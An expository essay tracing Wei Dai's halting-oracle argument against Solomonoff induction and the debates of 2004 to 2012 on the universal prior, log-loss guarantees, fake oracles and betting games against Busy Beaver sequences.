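# Wei Dai's halting-oracle argument against Solomonoff induction

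## Solomonoff induction and the alien black box, 2004 to 2005

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting what comes next in a stream of data. Ray Solomonoff, an American computer scientist, published it in 1964. The method treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Its supporters consider it the ideal of inductive reasoning. In 2005 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, answered them with a science fiction story in which people come to believe, on what looks like good evidence, that a device can do something no computer program can. A reasoner who follows Solomonoff's method can never come to believe this, however much evidence arrives.

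### Programs, halting and the universal prior

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's idealised computer, the Turing machine, is a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. It can work out anything that an ordinary program could with unlimited time and memory, and something is "computable" if a Turing machine can compute it.

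No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "never halts". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. The proof doesn't rule out a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that always answers correctly, as long as the device isn't a computer running a program.

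Solomonoff's recipe needs a starting distribution, the universal prior. Take the data as a string of bits, x. Each hypothesis μ_i gives a probability μ_i(x) that data from that source would begin with x. The universal prior is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μ_i(x)

The weights w(i) are all positive and add up to at most one. In the standard construction they roughly halve with each extra bit of program, so a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a weight near 2^-100. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Computing this ratio is Bayesian updating, equivalent to multiplying each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the data and then rescaling. The list of hypotheses has to include some badly behaved ones, such as programs that stop producing output partway through, because no program can list only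 the well-behaved ones, as Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). For Dai's argument, it matters only that every hypothesis on the list has a program.

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly. If a program could compute its predictions, a second program could use them to output, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the predictor should converge on it, but by construction it never does. Supporters therefore offer Solomonoff induction as a standard to approximate. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call it a gold standard and suggest that, thanks to Solomonoff, the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is arguably solved. Sterkenburg, by contrast, counts the restriction to computable sources as an inductive assumption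 like any other, and one that is hard to evaluate. In Dai's story, that assumption appears to be false.

### The aliens and the fraud-protection AI

The story appeared on the everything-list, a mailing list for people who took seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. A few days earlier Hal Finney, another cryptographer on the list, had summed up his own view there in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005). He used the universal distribution (UD, another name for the universal prior) to measure how much each universe or observer exists. An object's measure is the fraction of all possible programs that output it. Under the "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA), you should expect to find yourself among the objects of high measure. Finney was therefore using the prior for more than predicting bits, and on his view a universe that no program outputs has no measure.

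On 13 July Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined an advanced alien civilisation that contacts Earth and reports that some fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens say they can make black boxes that work as halting oracles, at one query per hour. They give Earth one free sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may open a box to see how it works. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing to contradict the claim, and many people are ready to buy. The artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its makers programmed it with Finney's UD and ASSA, so it declares that halting oracles have zero probability and that the sample has answered correctly by pure chance.

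The argument inside the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After enough successful tests, a reasonable person could give some credence to the claim that the box is a halting oracle.
2. Every hypothesis in the universal prior is a program, and no program is a halting oracle, so the prior gives the claim a probability of zero.
3. Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, and zero times anything is zero.
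4. So Bayesian updating from the universal prior fails to capture everything that counts as reasonable learning from experience.

Dai did not claim to have a solution. He noted that a prior over stronger machines has the same problem one level up, and he ended by asking whether human intuition might be at fault instead.

### What the zero applies to

"Zero probability" and "pure chance" are both a little imprecise. The mixture gives zero probability to the claim that the box is right about every program, but it gives a positive probability to any finite run of right answers, however long. This is because some program prints exactly those answers, if only from a stored table, and that program has a positive weight. The guarantee on log loss to which Solomonoff's defenders later appealed also depends on this fact. The AI doesn't have to attribute the box's record on the sample to luck either.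 It can suppose that the box holds a table, or that the box runs each program for a very long time and then reports whether it has stopped, but the AI can't suppose that the successes will continue forever.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel forwarded to the list a comment from his colleague Moshe Looks, who pointed out that the halting problem is undecidable only when programs can be of any length. Looks thought the AI would surely assign some probability to the hypothesis that the box worked for all programs up to some enormous size S, which would have been his own best guess about such a box. Dai agreed that the probability was positive and calculated that it was about 2^-S.

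The calculation uses Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Anyone who knows the first S binary digits of omega can in principle settle the halting problem for every program up to S bits long. They would run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted until the total reaches the number given by the known digits. Any program of S bits or fewer that is still running then will never halt, because halting would push the total above omega. Since omega's digits have no pattern that a program could exploit, the shortest program that prints the first S of them is about S bits long, which gives the weight of 2^-S.

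Dai then added a variation that I think is a stronger objection than the zero probability alone. In it, people have somehow established that the box is right about every program up to size S. However large S is, the AI still assigns a probability of only about 2^-100, less than one in 10^30, to the box being right up to size S + 100. Dai thought that a human would give that a fair chance, and that as S grew, the human's probability that the box is always right would approach some positive number while the AI's went to zero.

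Goertzel (2005) replied instead that a finite mind has no evidence that could distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so a correct theory of induction should give both claims the same probability. The universal prior gives the first claim zero probability and the second a positive probability, so it fails Goertzel's own test. He accepted this and blamed the algorithmic formalisation, but still believed that induction could be formalised another way.

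Finney defended the AI. In a long answer to Dai on 14 July, he granted that the disbelief in halting oracles doesn't come from observation. Even Newton's gravity, applied to point particles, would allow one in principle, though he said everybody assumes this is a flaw in the theory. The disbelief comes from a conviction that nothing infinite exists as an object one can interact with, and Finney doubted that any finite set of observations could justify abandoning it. He argued that a trick by the aliens might require extremely large numbers, but a real oracle would require infinities, and anyone sceptical of the first should be infinitely more sceptical of the second. He therefore accepted the second and third premises and rejected the first, concluding that the aliens are cheating and that people who think otherwise are confused.

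### Could tests show that the box is real?

The first premise also depends on what the scientists' tests could establish, which the story passes over quickly. Harvey Friedman, a logician at Ohio State University, had started an argument about this a year earlier on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. In his version, "hyperaliens" leave behind a Crystal Ball that shows whether a Turing machine with at most 100 instructions halts. The limit of 100 was only his best guess at how few instructions could encode an interesting mathematical question (Friedman, 2004).

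Unlike Dai's box, the Crystal Ball needs only a finite table of answers, because there are finitely many machines within its size limit, and the universal prior includes that table. But the ball raises the same problem of trust. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, believed he could write a machine within the limit that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is false. If the ball answered "doesn't halt", would that prove Goldbach to anyone's satisfaction? Friedman (2004), replying under the same heading, thought it would come close, and that after suitable experiments on the ball as a black box, the result would be more convincing than anything known in science or engineering outside mathematics.

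Chow (2004) then imagined a second party of aliens, who call the first party, the hyperaliens, charlatans. They say the hyperaliens have monitored human mathematics, know which questions humans can verify answers to, and have loaded the ball with the right answers to exactly those questions. The second party is selling an ordinary computer that is 10^100 times faster than any on Earth. Chow saw no real difference between believing one party and believing the other.

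Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, accepted that refuting this "paranoia" was the big problem. He proposed choosing the test machines at random, so that nobody could prepare for them, and asking the second party for a machine on which the ball fails. He wanted tests so good that any two balls that passed them would never disagree. He called the task deep but "very doable", though it remained a plan. Random choice defeats an impostor that relies on knowing the questions beforehand, but it does little against one that can simulate any machine for an immensely long time.

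Finney (2005) raised the same worry on the everything-list on 15 July 2005. He asked what would happen if the aliens had merely discovered that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether this is true is still unknown. Humans can test the box on problems they have already solved, or on problems where they can check its answer. A fast enough solver would pass both kinds of test, and is much easier to believe in than an oracle. Finney added that a box which solved every problem put to it would probably be worth the money anyway.

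A week later, Dai made two suggestions. The first was to use the box to search for a proof that settles P versus NP. Although the box only answers "halts" or "never halts", the tester can ask it about a program that looks for a proof and halts only on finding one whose first digit is 1, then do the same for each later digit until the answers spell out the proof. The second was to build random hard problems around solutions chosen in advance, such as route-planning problems whose shortest route the tester already knows. Finney replied that P versus NP might be undecidable from current axioms, and that problems with a planted solution might be easier than typical ones. Also, if P equals NP, the shortest route can be found quickly, so the aliens' solver would pass the second test too.

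### Halting, not halting, and the impostor

By 2010 the discussion had moved to LessWrong, a forum about rationality, where Dai (2010) repeated in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent with the universal prior could never realise that the prior is wrong. Doubters on the forum pointed out that one of the box's answers is harder to test than the other. If the box answers "halts", a tester can run the program and wait for it to stop. If it answers "never halts", waiting cannot confirm the answer, so the tester needs a proof. But the aliens could already have found any proof that humans have, so the tests cover only the easy cases and not the hard ones for which people want an oracle.

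In some of the hard cases, the standard axioms of set theory can't settle whether a Turing machine halts. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes one such machine. If the box classified it as running forever, a tester who relied on those axioms couldn't check the answer.

One of the doubters proposed a specific fake halting oracle. It answers "halts" if there is a proof shorter than 3^^^3 bits that the program halts, and "never halts" otherwise. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes. The device is computable, so the universal prior gives it a positive weight. That weight is fairly large because the prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, and the program that searches all those proofs is short. The doubter held that no experiment within the resources of the universe could distinguish the device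 from a real halting oracle.

Dai replied with a program that should catch it. Call the impostor's system of proof T, and let P be a program that works as follows:

1. P goes through every proof in T shorter than N bits and lists all the programs that these proofs show to halt.
2. P looks for itself on the list.
3. If P is there, it loops forever. If it isn't, it halts.

Suppose T proves only truths. If P were on the list, T would have proved that P halts, but P would loop, which is a contradiction. So P is not on the list and therefore halts, but T has no proof of this shorter than N bits. If the box is asked whether P halts, a true oracle answers "halts" and the impostor answers "never halts".

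Another participant objected that nobody could run this test, since P has to go through something like 2^N proofs and the universe won't last that long. This doesn't rule out the test, because the tester never runs P. The tester only hands over its text, and already knows the right answer from the argument just given. A more serious problem is that the tester has to guess T, or a stronger system. Dai's reasoning about P is itself a short proof in any system that also assumes T is sound, so an impostor using that stronger system gets P right. The tester can then write a new P for the stronger system, but the aliens could have allowed for that too, or added a routine that spots trick questions of this sort. Every computable impostor fails on some program, but a tester who can't open the box doesn't know which one.

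### Why a conversation is not enough

A better method of questioning might seem to get around this. For example, aliens who had solved chess could use an interactive proof to convince humans that White can force a win, if that is true, without handing over the solution. In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest computing power asks a much stronger prover a series of partly random questions. The prover can get the verifier to accept the claim at least two thirds of the time if White really can force a win, but at most one third of the time if White can't. Repeating the process makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes. The method works for every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

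The verifier can ask only a limited number of questions of limited length, so the conversation can go only finitely many ways. An ordinary computer with enough time can work through them all, without an oracle, and pick the replies most likely to convince the verifier. It could therefore convince humans that it is a halting oracle whenever a true oracle could.

Chow had made an early version of this point to Friedman in 2004. He wrote that if the question is whether a machine halts within 10^100 steps, such methods can expose an impostor with high probability and very little effort. He could see no finite certificate that would do the same for halting with no step limit. Clever tests let humans check more steps, but still only a finite number. Bruno Marchal reached a similar conclusion in 2005, when he replied to Dai and Finney that passing the tests would show only how advanced the aliens'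 mathematics was.

Dai didn't claim to have a test that would settle the matter. He deferred on the technical side to Friedman, who he said knew far more about it, but offered his own argument about probabilities. Testers of most devices eventually dismiss elaborate cheats because the cheat would be harder to build than the real thing, but one doubter had argued that faking a halting oracle never becomes harder than building one. Dai replied that if physics allows halting oracles, building one must at some point be easier than faking one, so testers' credence in a real oracle should rise as they rule out cheats. The doubter conceded this and wondered whether the size of the box might be a clue, given the limits on how small computing parts can be.

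This reply seems right about the first premise, which requires only some credence, not proof. A person might start with one chance in a trillion that the box is genuine. Each time an impostor fails a test, part of its probability moves to the genuine oracle. The AI in the story gives the oracle zero probability, so all of the failed impostor's probability moves to the remaining impostors. The lack of a decisive test limits how far the person's credence can reasonably rise, perhaps severely, but it is no reason to start from exactly zero. Finney came close to granting this within days of the original post. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), he listed Dai's story among the challenges to his own view and wrote that people should not adopt the distribution as the foundation of the multiverse unless they are absolutely certain that halting oracles can't exist.

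## Could a person predict better? The exchanges of 2008 to 2012

If people can come to believe in the black box and Solomonoff induction can't, people should be able to predict some things better. Dai argued this in 2008, using an example that doesn't involve aliens. By the following May he had conceded that a person has no such advantage if a computer could imitate their thinking. The discussion then turned to people who think with the help of an oracle, and to whether an ideal reasoner needs anything besides good predictions.

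### A sequence nobody can compute

The example came up in the discussion of a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong in 2009. In the post, *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether programs halt. He argued that people couldn't tell from the flashes alone that the answers were true, unless they already had the mathematical ability to work them out. They would have to trust the light from the start, and it would have to happen to work. In the discussion he added that the definition of Solomonoff induction doesn't refer to whether its models are true. Every computable probability distribution is in the mixture, so the mixture does as well as any computable form of uncertainty, up to a constant.

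Dai pointed out that this implies nobody who reasons like a Turing machine should be able to beat Solomonoff induction at pure prediction by more than a constant, even on an uncomputable sequence. He thought the Busy Beaver numbers were a counterexample. BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running n-state Turing machine that eventually stops. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the sixth is too large to write out in ordinary notation. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem by identifying any n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps as one that will never stop.

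Dai's sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. After each symbol, the predictor estimates the probability that another 0 will ever appear. During a long run of 1s, programs that predict a 0 too early are eliminated, while programs that print 1s forever keep their weight. Dai argued that Solomonoff's probability of another 0 would fall arbitrarily close to zero. A human mathematician would recognise that the sequence might be uncomputable and would keep the probability above some fixed level.

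Yudkowsky replied that "will a 0 ever come?" is a different question from "is the next symbol 0?", and that the guarantee concerns the next symbol. After a long run of 1s, the mathematician's probability that the next symbol is 0 also approaches zero. If someone kept asking the mathematician for that probability, the answers would form a computable distribution, which is already in the mixture. Yudkowsky thought it would be inconsistent for the mathematician to be sure that a 0 will come and also fairly sure that no number of 1s they could name would be high enough. He said that if the game let the mathematician answer the "ever" question separately, it should let the Solomonoff predictor do so too.

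A forecaster can consistently be certain that a 0 will come eventually while thinking it very unlikely that a 0 will come next. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 1/(m+1) to a 0 at the m-th place in a run of ones. The chance of at least M ones in a row is then 1/(M+1), which approaches zero as M grows, so the forecaster is certain that the run will end. Yet if the run reaches the millionth place, the forecaster gives a 0 there only about one chance in a million.

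But this works only because the forecaster rules out an endless run of 1s from the start. A consistent forecaster who gives an endless run even a small probability must lower the chance of another 0 towards zero as the 1s go on, as Solomonoff induction does. A mathematician can keep that chance above, say, 50% at every possible length only if they are certain that the run will end.

### The guarantee on log loss

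The argument resumed in May 2009 on One Logic, another mailing list. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) agreed with Abram Demski, a fellow member, that there is no reason to assume the universe is computable, as the universal prior seemed to do. Yudkowsky answered that the prior is meant to beat any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. People can reason about systems they think are uncomputable, but if their reasoning is computable, it appears in the mixture.

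The theorem behind this reply uses log loss. At each step, a predictor pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% costs one bit whatever happens, a forecast of 99% costs about 0.0145 bits if it is right, and a forecast of 1% for something that then happens costs about 6.6 bits. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive symbols gives the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss on a sequence x is −log ξ(x) for Solomonoff induction and −log μ_i(x) for a rival with a place in the mixture. The proof, which Yudkowsky outlined on the list and Sterkenburg sets out formally, takes two lines:

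ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μ_i(x)

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ_i(x) − log w(i)

The first line is true because ξ(x) is a sum with no negative terms, and w(i)μ_i(x) is one of the terms. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the second. Solomonoff induction therefore loses at most −log w(i) bits more than the rival, and −log w(i) is roughly the length of the rival's program. The proof holds wherever x came from, whether it is the digits of pi, a series of coin flips or the output of a halting oracle.

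Suppose a person tests the black box on 1,000 questions whose answers humans can check. The person and the Solomonoff predictor both see each question and the box's answer, then forecast whether the check will agree. If the person says 99% each time and the box passes every check, the person loses about 14.5 bits in total. If the person's method has a weight of 2^-100, the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 114.5 bits. Treating each answer as a coin flip, which is how the AI in Dai's story talks about the box, would lose 1,000 bits. The predictor can give the box worse than even odds on at most 114 of the 1,000 checks, because each such forecast loses more than one bit.

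The weight of 2^-100 is too high for a program that describes a whole person. Yudkowsky's explainer *Solomonoff induction* (2015) states the guarantee in terms of an exact copy of the reader, which is in the mixture but starts with a very low weight because it is so complex. A full description of a human brain might take quadrillions of bits, and a weight that low would make the guarantee useless within a human lifetime. But a short program can predict that a box with a good record will keep answering correctly, and the guarantee holds against that program too.

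The mixture can predict well without containing the truth, including in cases less exotic than the box. For example, a coin's chance of landing heads might be an uncomputable number. No simple coin-tossing hypothesis in the mixture has exactly that bias, but a short program can estimate it from the tosses so far. If the coin is close to fair, the program will typically lose only about ten bits more over a million tosses than someone who knows the exact bias. Hutter (2006) showed in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the universal prior does at least as well as any computable mixture of this sort, up to a constant, even when the source is uncomputable.

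On 29 May Dai agreed that a human, if computable, couldn't beat Solomonoff's distribution in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics didn't seem to help. Less than two weeks later he remembered his Busy Beaver example and began looking for games scored in other ways, such as by money or the number of correct guesses.

### A person with an oracle

After his concession, Dai asked what would happen if people used uncomputable physics to extend their own minds, so that their thinking was no longer computable. Such a person might have an uncomputable prior, which might beat Solomonoff's. He first thought that a Bayesian agent couldn't do the same, since it isn't supposed to change its prior. But perhaps the agent could build a hypercomputer, a machine that can do what no Turing machine can, and together they would amount to a larger agent with an uncomputable prior.

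Whether a person could predict better than Solomonoff induction depends on who can see the oracle's answers. Suppose only the person can, and the sequence to predict is the binary digits of Chaitin's omega. To find the first digit, the person asks the oracle whether a certain program halts. This program runs all other programs in parallel, adds up the probabilities of those that have halted, and stops once the total passes one half. If it halts, the digit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The person finds the next digit by asking again with a threshold of one quarter if the first digit was 0, or three quarters if it was 1, and so on.

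The person predicts every digit correctly and loses nothing. Solomonoff induction cannot find a pattern in the digits, so it loses about one bit on each. After 1,000 digits it is about 1,000 bits behind, and the gap grows without limit.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a person with a private oracle isn't a computable predictor and has no weight in the mixture. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a companion result that covers uncomputable rivals, but only if a computable source generates the data. The source's probabilities are then the best forecasts on average, so a predictor that stays close to them can't do much worse on average than any rival, computable or not. Omega's digits don't come from a computable source, so this result doesn't apply to them either.

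One LessWrong participant argued that the comparison is fair only if the person and the Solomonoff inductor can both see the oracle's answers. If the person may press the buttons on the box, then an AI that uses Solomonoff induction may too. Both then have to decide how to use the answers on the screen, and the Solomonoff mixture already includes every computable way of predicting from them. The other participant, who had been thinking of Solomonoff induction as a mathematical abstraction that can't press buttons, accepted the correction.

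Dai later collected his questions in a LessWrong post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (Dai, 2012), and a commenter there described a computable strategy for trusting the box. The predictor gives the aliens some programs, notes which ones they say will halt, and runs them all. If some of those programs halt and none of the others do, the predictor starts using the aliens' answers to forecast when new programs will halt. It gives a program that they say runs forever no chance of halting at any step, and gives the others a small chance at every step. In case the aliens are frauds, it mixes these forecasts equally with those of a fallback method, which keeps its total loss within one bit of the better method's. The commenter concluded that since the strategy is computable, Solomonoff induction will find it.

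The conclusion is right, but the predictor doesn't need the aliens for this task. Since long running times carry no penalty, the mixture includes hypotheses that run the program in question and check whether it has stopped by a given step. An oracle's answers help the predictor only with data that no program could have worked out. The simplest example from later discussions on LessWrong has two orbs that both output omega's digits. Each digit from the first orb takes about one bit to encode, but after a while the second orb's digits take almost none, because a short program can copy them from the first.

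### The sheet of omega's digits

In 2011 a LessWrong contributor proposed a case in which Solomonoff induction would seem unable to learn from success. The aliens sell a sheet of paper instead of a box. On it are 1,000 binary digits, which they say are the first digits of omega. People quickly verify the first few digits, then a few more over the next couple of generations. Because no program can predict the digits, the contributor argued, Solomonoff induction gives the next digit a 50% chance of being correct, however many earlier digits have been verified, while people would become more and more confident in the whole sheet.

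This overlooks that the predictor's data already includes the sheet. The sheet's digits add about 1,000 bits to its loss, but people couldn't have foreseen them either. A short program can then predict the verified digits by copying them from the sheet. Each match doubles this program's odds relative to a program that treats the verified digits as coin flips. If those odds start at 2^-30, they are even after 30 matches and about 1,000 to 1 in favor of copying after 40. If these are the only two hypotheses that matter, the predictor then gives the next digit on the sheet a probability above 99.9%.

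The starting odds depend on the programming language that defines the prior. Omega's digits are so hard to verify that people might never check 30 of them, and a person could well come to trust the sheet before the predictor assigns it a high probability. But that advantage is a fixed number of bits, and the predictor doesn't stay at 50% forever. The person's odds and the predictor's must also allow for the possibility that the aliens worked out the first 60 digits by brute force and made up the rest.

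### Accurate beliefs about things nobody will check

The copying program doesn't address the contributor's further point. Nobody will ever verify most of the digits on the sheet, but each is still right or wrong. If they are all right, people who trust the sheet hold a more accurate belief than Solomonoff induction does, even if they would struggle to win bets with it.

Dai's variation on the black box from 2005 has the same structure. If a box is right up to size S, the AI gives it only about a 2^-100 chance of being right up to size S + 100. The chance is so low because the extra answers contain about 100 bits of information that no program could have supplied, so the predictor has to spread its probability over something like 2^100 possible sets of answers. A person without an oracle can't say which set is correct either. The person can give the box a fair chance of being correct, whatever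 its answers turn out to be, but this belief about the box doesn't help them predict which answers will appear.

Some participants denied that the predictor was missing anything. On one view, Solomonoff induction has beliefs only about future observations, and it can outperform humans in some games even though humans may have a richer structure of beliefs. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argued that the predictor assigns no probability to whether the aliens' device is an oracle, because it assigns probabilities only to observations. The predictor never receives data that it had ruled out. If this is right, Dai should have written that the prior assigns the claim no probability, rather than zero probability. That correction does little to defend the prior as a complete ideal of reasoning, because a reasoner that can't consider a claim can't come to believe it.

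Others suggested that the programs could contain the belief. A program can include a logical theory about halting oracles, use it to make forecasts, and gain weight when the forecasts succeed. One participant objected that computing what a believer would say is different from believing it, and that the predictor could forecast a person's words perfectly and still treat the person as mistaken. Another replied that the predictor has no separate place to represent that judgment. Its forecasts are a weighted mixture of the programs' forecasts, and a program that gave the box no chance of passing a particular test loses all its weight when the box passes.

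This reply works only for tests that someone carries out. Two programs could always make the same forecasts even if one uses a theory on which the box is an oracle and the other uses a theory on which the box is right whenever anyone can check. No data could change their relative weights. It may not be clear which theory a program contains, since its instructions only describe operations such as adding 1 to a register. A later critic on LessWrong gave the example of a program that calculates with rounded numbers. Nothing in the program settles whether the world is rounded or the program is approximating a world of exact quantities. A person has no better data about the box, but can at least state both theories and prefer the simpler one.

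In June 2009, in the thread that Dai had started, Demski accepted that a prior which computers can approximate wouldn't strictly dominate Solomonoff's. He still hoped for one with additional properties, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle given enough evidence. By 2012 Dai was asking whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction might do as well as any other agent, "even though it wouldn't have what we'd consider correct beliefs".

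The contributor who came up with the sheet conceded that the disagreement might be about intuition and semantics, since there was no obvious practical way to turn it into a disagreement about predictions. That may satisfy someone who wants only predictions from a theory of induction, but it wouldn't have satisfied Finney, whose measure of existence assigns zero to a universe with a halting oracle, however well the distribution predicts what its inhabitants will see.

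## From predictions to bets, 2009 to 2011

The games Dai looked for after his concession of May 2009 require a predictor to turn its forecasts into choices. Log loss varies smoothly with the probability in a forecast, but a choice depends only on which side of some threshold that probability falls. If a correct guess pays the same for either bit, a predictor that assigns 1 a probability of 50.1% guesses 1, and a predictor that assigns it 49.9% guesses 0. One wins the round and the other loses, even though their log losses differ by less than 0.006 bits whichever bit comes.

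### The being that always picks the other bit

In Dai's first game, posted on 10 June 2009, the Solomonoff predictor competes against a very simple program that always guesses 0. In each round, both players guess the next bit. A hyperintelligent being uses a hypercomputer to work out exactly to which bit the predictor assigns the higher probability, then supplies the other one.

The predictor is wrong in every round. The rival is right whenever the predictor guesses 1, and this must happen infinitely often. If the predictor guessed 0 in every round after some point, the being would supply only 1s from then on. A sequence that ends that way is computable, so the predictor would learn to guess 1. The rival's lead in correct guesses therefore grows without limit.

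Yudkowsky agreed that such traps are easy to build. He imagined an environment that places ladies and tigers behind doors so that one decision process always opens the wrong door. Almost any other process would beat it, including "always choose the door on the right". But he expected the predictor's probabilities to approach 50%, so that on log loss it would fall only a finite amount behind a program that treats the bits as coin flips.

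The guarantee on log loss shows that he was right. Suppose the coin-flip program has a weight of 2^-20. The predictor's total loss after n rounds is then at most n + 20 bits. It is also at least n bits, because the predictor never gives the bit that arrives more than a 50% chance. Its misplaced confidence can therefore add at most 20 bits over the entire game. Giving the wrong bit a 60% chance adds 0.32 bits, so the predictor can be that confident in at most 62 rounds. It can give the wrong bit a chance of 51% or more in at most 686 rounds. In all other rounds its probabilities are almost even, but it must still name a bit, and the being makes sure that the bit is wrong.

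Dai replied that some theorems about Solomonoff induction do count wrong guesses, including one by Hutter. Those theorems assume the data come from a computable source, but the being is not computable. Yudkowsky answered that this was "more the worse" for the theorems. He considered beliefs simpler than decisions and preferred to start from a proof about beliefs. He also suspected Dai of assuming an adversary strictly more intelligent than the player, which he said is the kind of reasoning that leads people to adopt randomised algorithms.

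When the game came up again on LessWrong in 2011, one reader called it unfair because it artificially magnifies infinitesimal errors, and said the problem disappears if the predictor can answer "I don't know". The reply was that people sometimes have to act, and that real life can be unfair too. The game does show that a predictor can have a guarantee on its log loss without having one on how many of its guesses are correct. But it gives little reason to prefer another method, because every fixed rule for guessing has some sequence on which it is always wrong.

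### A betting game without an adversary

Yudkowsky asked whether there was a more natural case, and Dai posted one on 12 June. It reuses the 2008 pattern, in which a 0 follows each run of 1s, but the runs now have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^-100 whatever the next bit is. Betting on 0 is therefore the better choice only when the chance of a 0 is above 2^-100, about one in 10^30.

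The first three 0s come in rounds 2, 9 and 117. The fourth comes after another BB(8) ones. Someone who bets on 0 until it arrives wins 1 but gives up BB(8)/2^100, and BB(8) is so large that dividing it by 2^100 hardly matters. Dai concluded that, apart from the first few rounds, a person should always bet on 1. The person can't compute when the next 0 will come, but can prove that betting on 0 until then would give up more than it wins.

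The Solomonoff predictor also assigns a high probability to 1s, but Dai argued that it isn't high enough. Once the run for BB(2^n) has ended, that number is in the predictor's data, so a program needs no extra length to describe it. A program that prints only 1s from then on, except for a 0 in round 2 × BB(2^n), is only slightly longer than one that prints only 1s. If it is 40 bits longer, it has about 2^-40 times the weight, which is far above the threshold. So the predictor bets on 0 in that round and gets nothing. The same happens in round BB(2^n)^2 × 3 + 4, and in other rounds with short descriptions. A LessWrong reader later asked why the predictor wouldn't just follow its best explanation, the endless 1s. Dai answered that it weighs every explanation that the data haven't contradicted.

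The predictor isn't betting on 0 when the real 0 comes. BB(2^n) settles the halting problem for machines with up to 2^n states. The next number in the sequence settles it for machines with up to twice as many, which takes on the order of 2^n more bits of information. So for large n, the predictor gives the right round a chance far below 2^-100. It loses only 2^-100 on each wasted bet, but if every run contains some, it falls behind the person without limit.

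This is a sketch of a proof, and the uncertain step is the claim that the wasted bets never stop. After many runs in which no 0 came at twice the previous number, the predictor gives less weight to programs that predict one there. Programs that predict a 0 at other simple rounds may take their place, but a proof would have to show that in infinitely many runs the predictor gives a 0 at some such round more than a 2^-100 chance. It would also have to account for the programming language, which affects the length of a description, so "under 100 bits" doesn't translate exactly into a probability above 2^-100.

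The log-loss guarantee makes the task harder because the predictor's total log loss can exceed that of any computable forecaster by at most a constant number of bits. Each wasted bet adds at least 1.4 × 2^-100 bits to the predictor's loss, so infinitely many would add an unlimited number of bits. The proof must therefore rule out a computable forecaster that gives almost no chance to the simple rounds and still does as well as the predictor when the real 0s occur.

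Dai anticipated another objection, that the predictor's losses become extremely rare as the runs grow. He suggested replacing the Busy Beaver numbers with a slower sequence, in which each number is the smallest that can't be described in 100 bits or fewer given the earlier ones. There are fewer than 2^101 such descriptions, so he reasoned that each number is at most 2^101 larger than the last. But these shorter gaps undermine the person's strategy. Betting on 0 for all 2^101 rounds gives up at most 2 and wins 1, which is better than betting on 1 if the 0 comes in the first half. Raising the limit to 200 bits without changing the payoffs should restore the person's advantage. The steadier pace would still give the predictor more chances to learn which rounds don't contain a 0.

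A critic on LessWrong objected that the game is unfair because the person knows how the sequence was made and the predictor starts with no information. A person who didn't know the source and saw a few 0s and then a very long run of 1s might conclude that the run lengths were Busy Beaver numbers, when the long run's length was 3^^^3 minus somebody's telephone number. Tuning a predictor to do better in one universe would make it do worse in others that look similar.

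Dai accepted that recognising such a sequence unaided is a deep problem, and compared it to telling a halting oracle from an impostor. But he answered that the usual case for the universal prior is that, in a computable environment, it does about as well as any computable agent, even one with inside information. Yudkowsky and others had extended this claim to uncomputable environments, and Dai was attacking the extension. His answer is fair, because "always bet on 1" is a computable strategy however the person came to choose it, so a general guarantee about bets would have to cover it. It doesn't settle whether people would do better than the predictor without a hint. Dai first said that adding a rule about Busy Beaver numbers would surely improve the predictor across all uncomputable universes, then withdrew the "surely".

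### Betting with probabilities that nobody can calculate

The person in the betting game reasons about quantities they can't compute. Dai had proposed this kind of reasoning as a general method the day before he posted the game. Suppose someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100). Nobody knows either number, but the Busy Beaver function BB is strictly increasing, so the ratio is above 1 and the bet is better than a guaranteed payment of 1.

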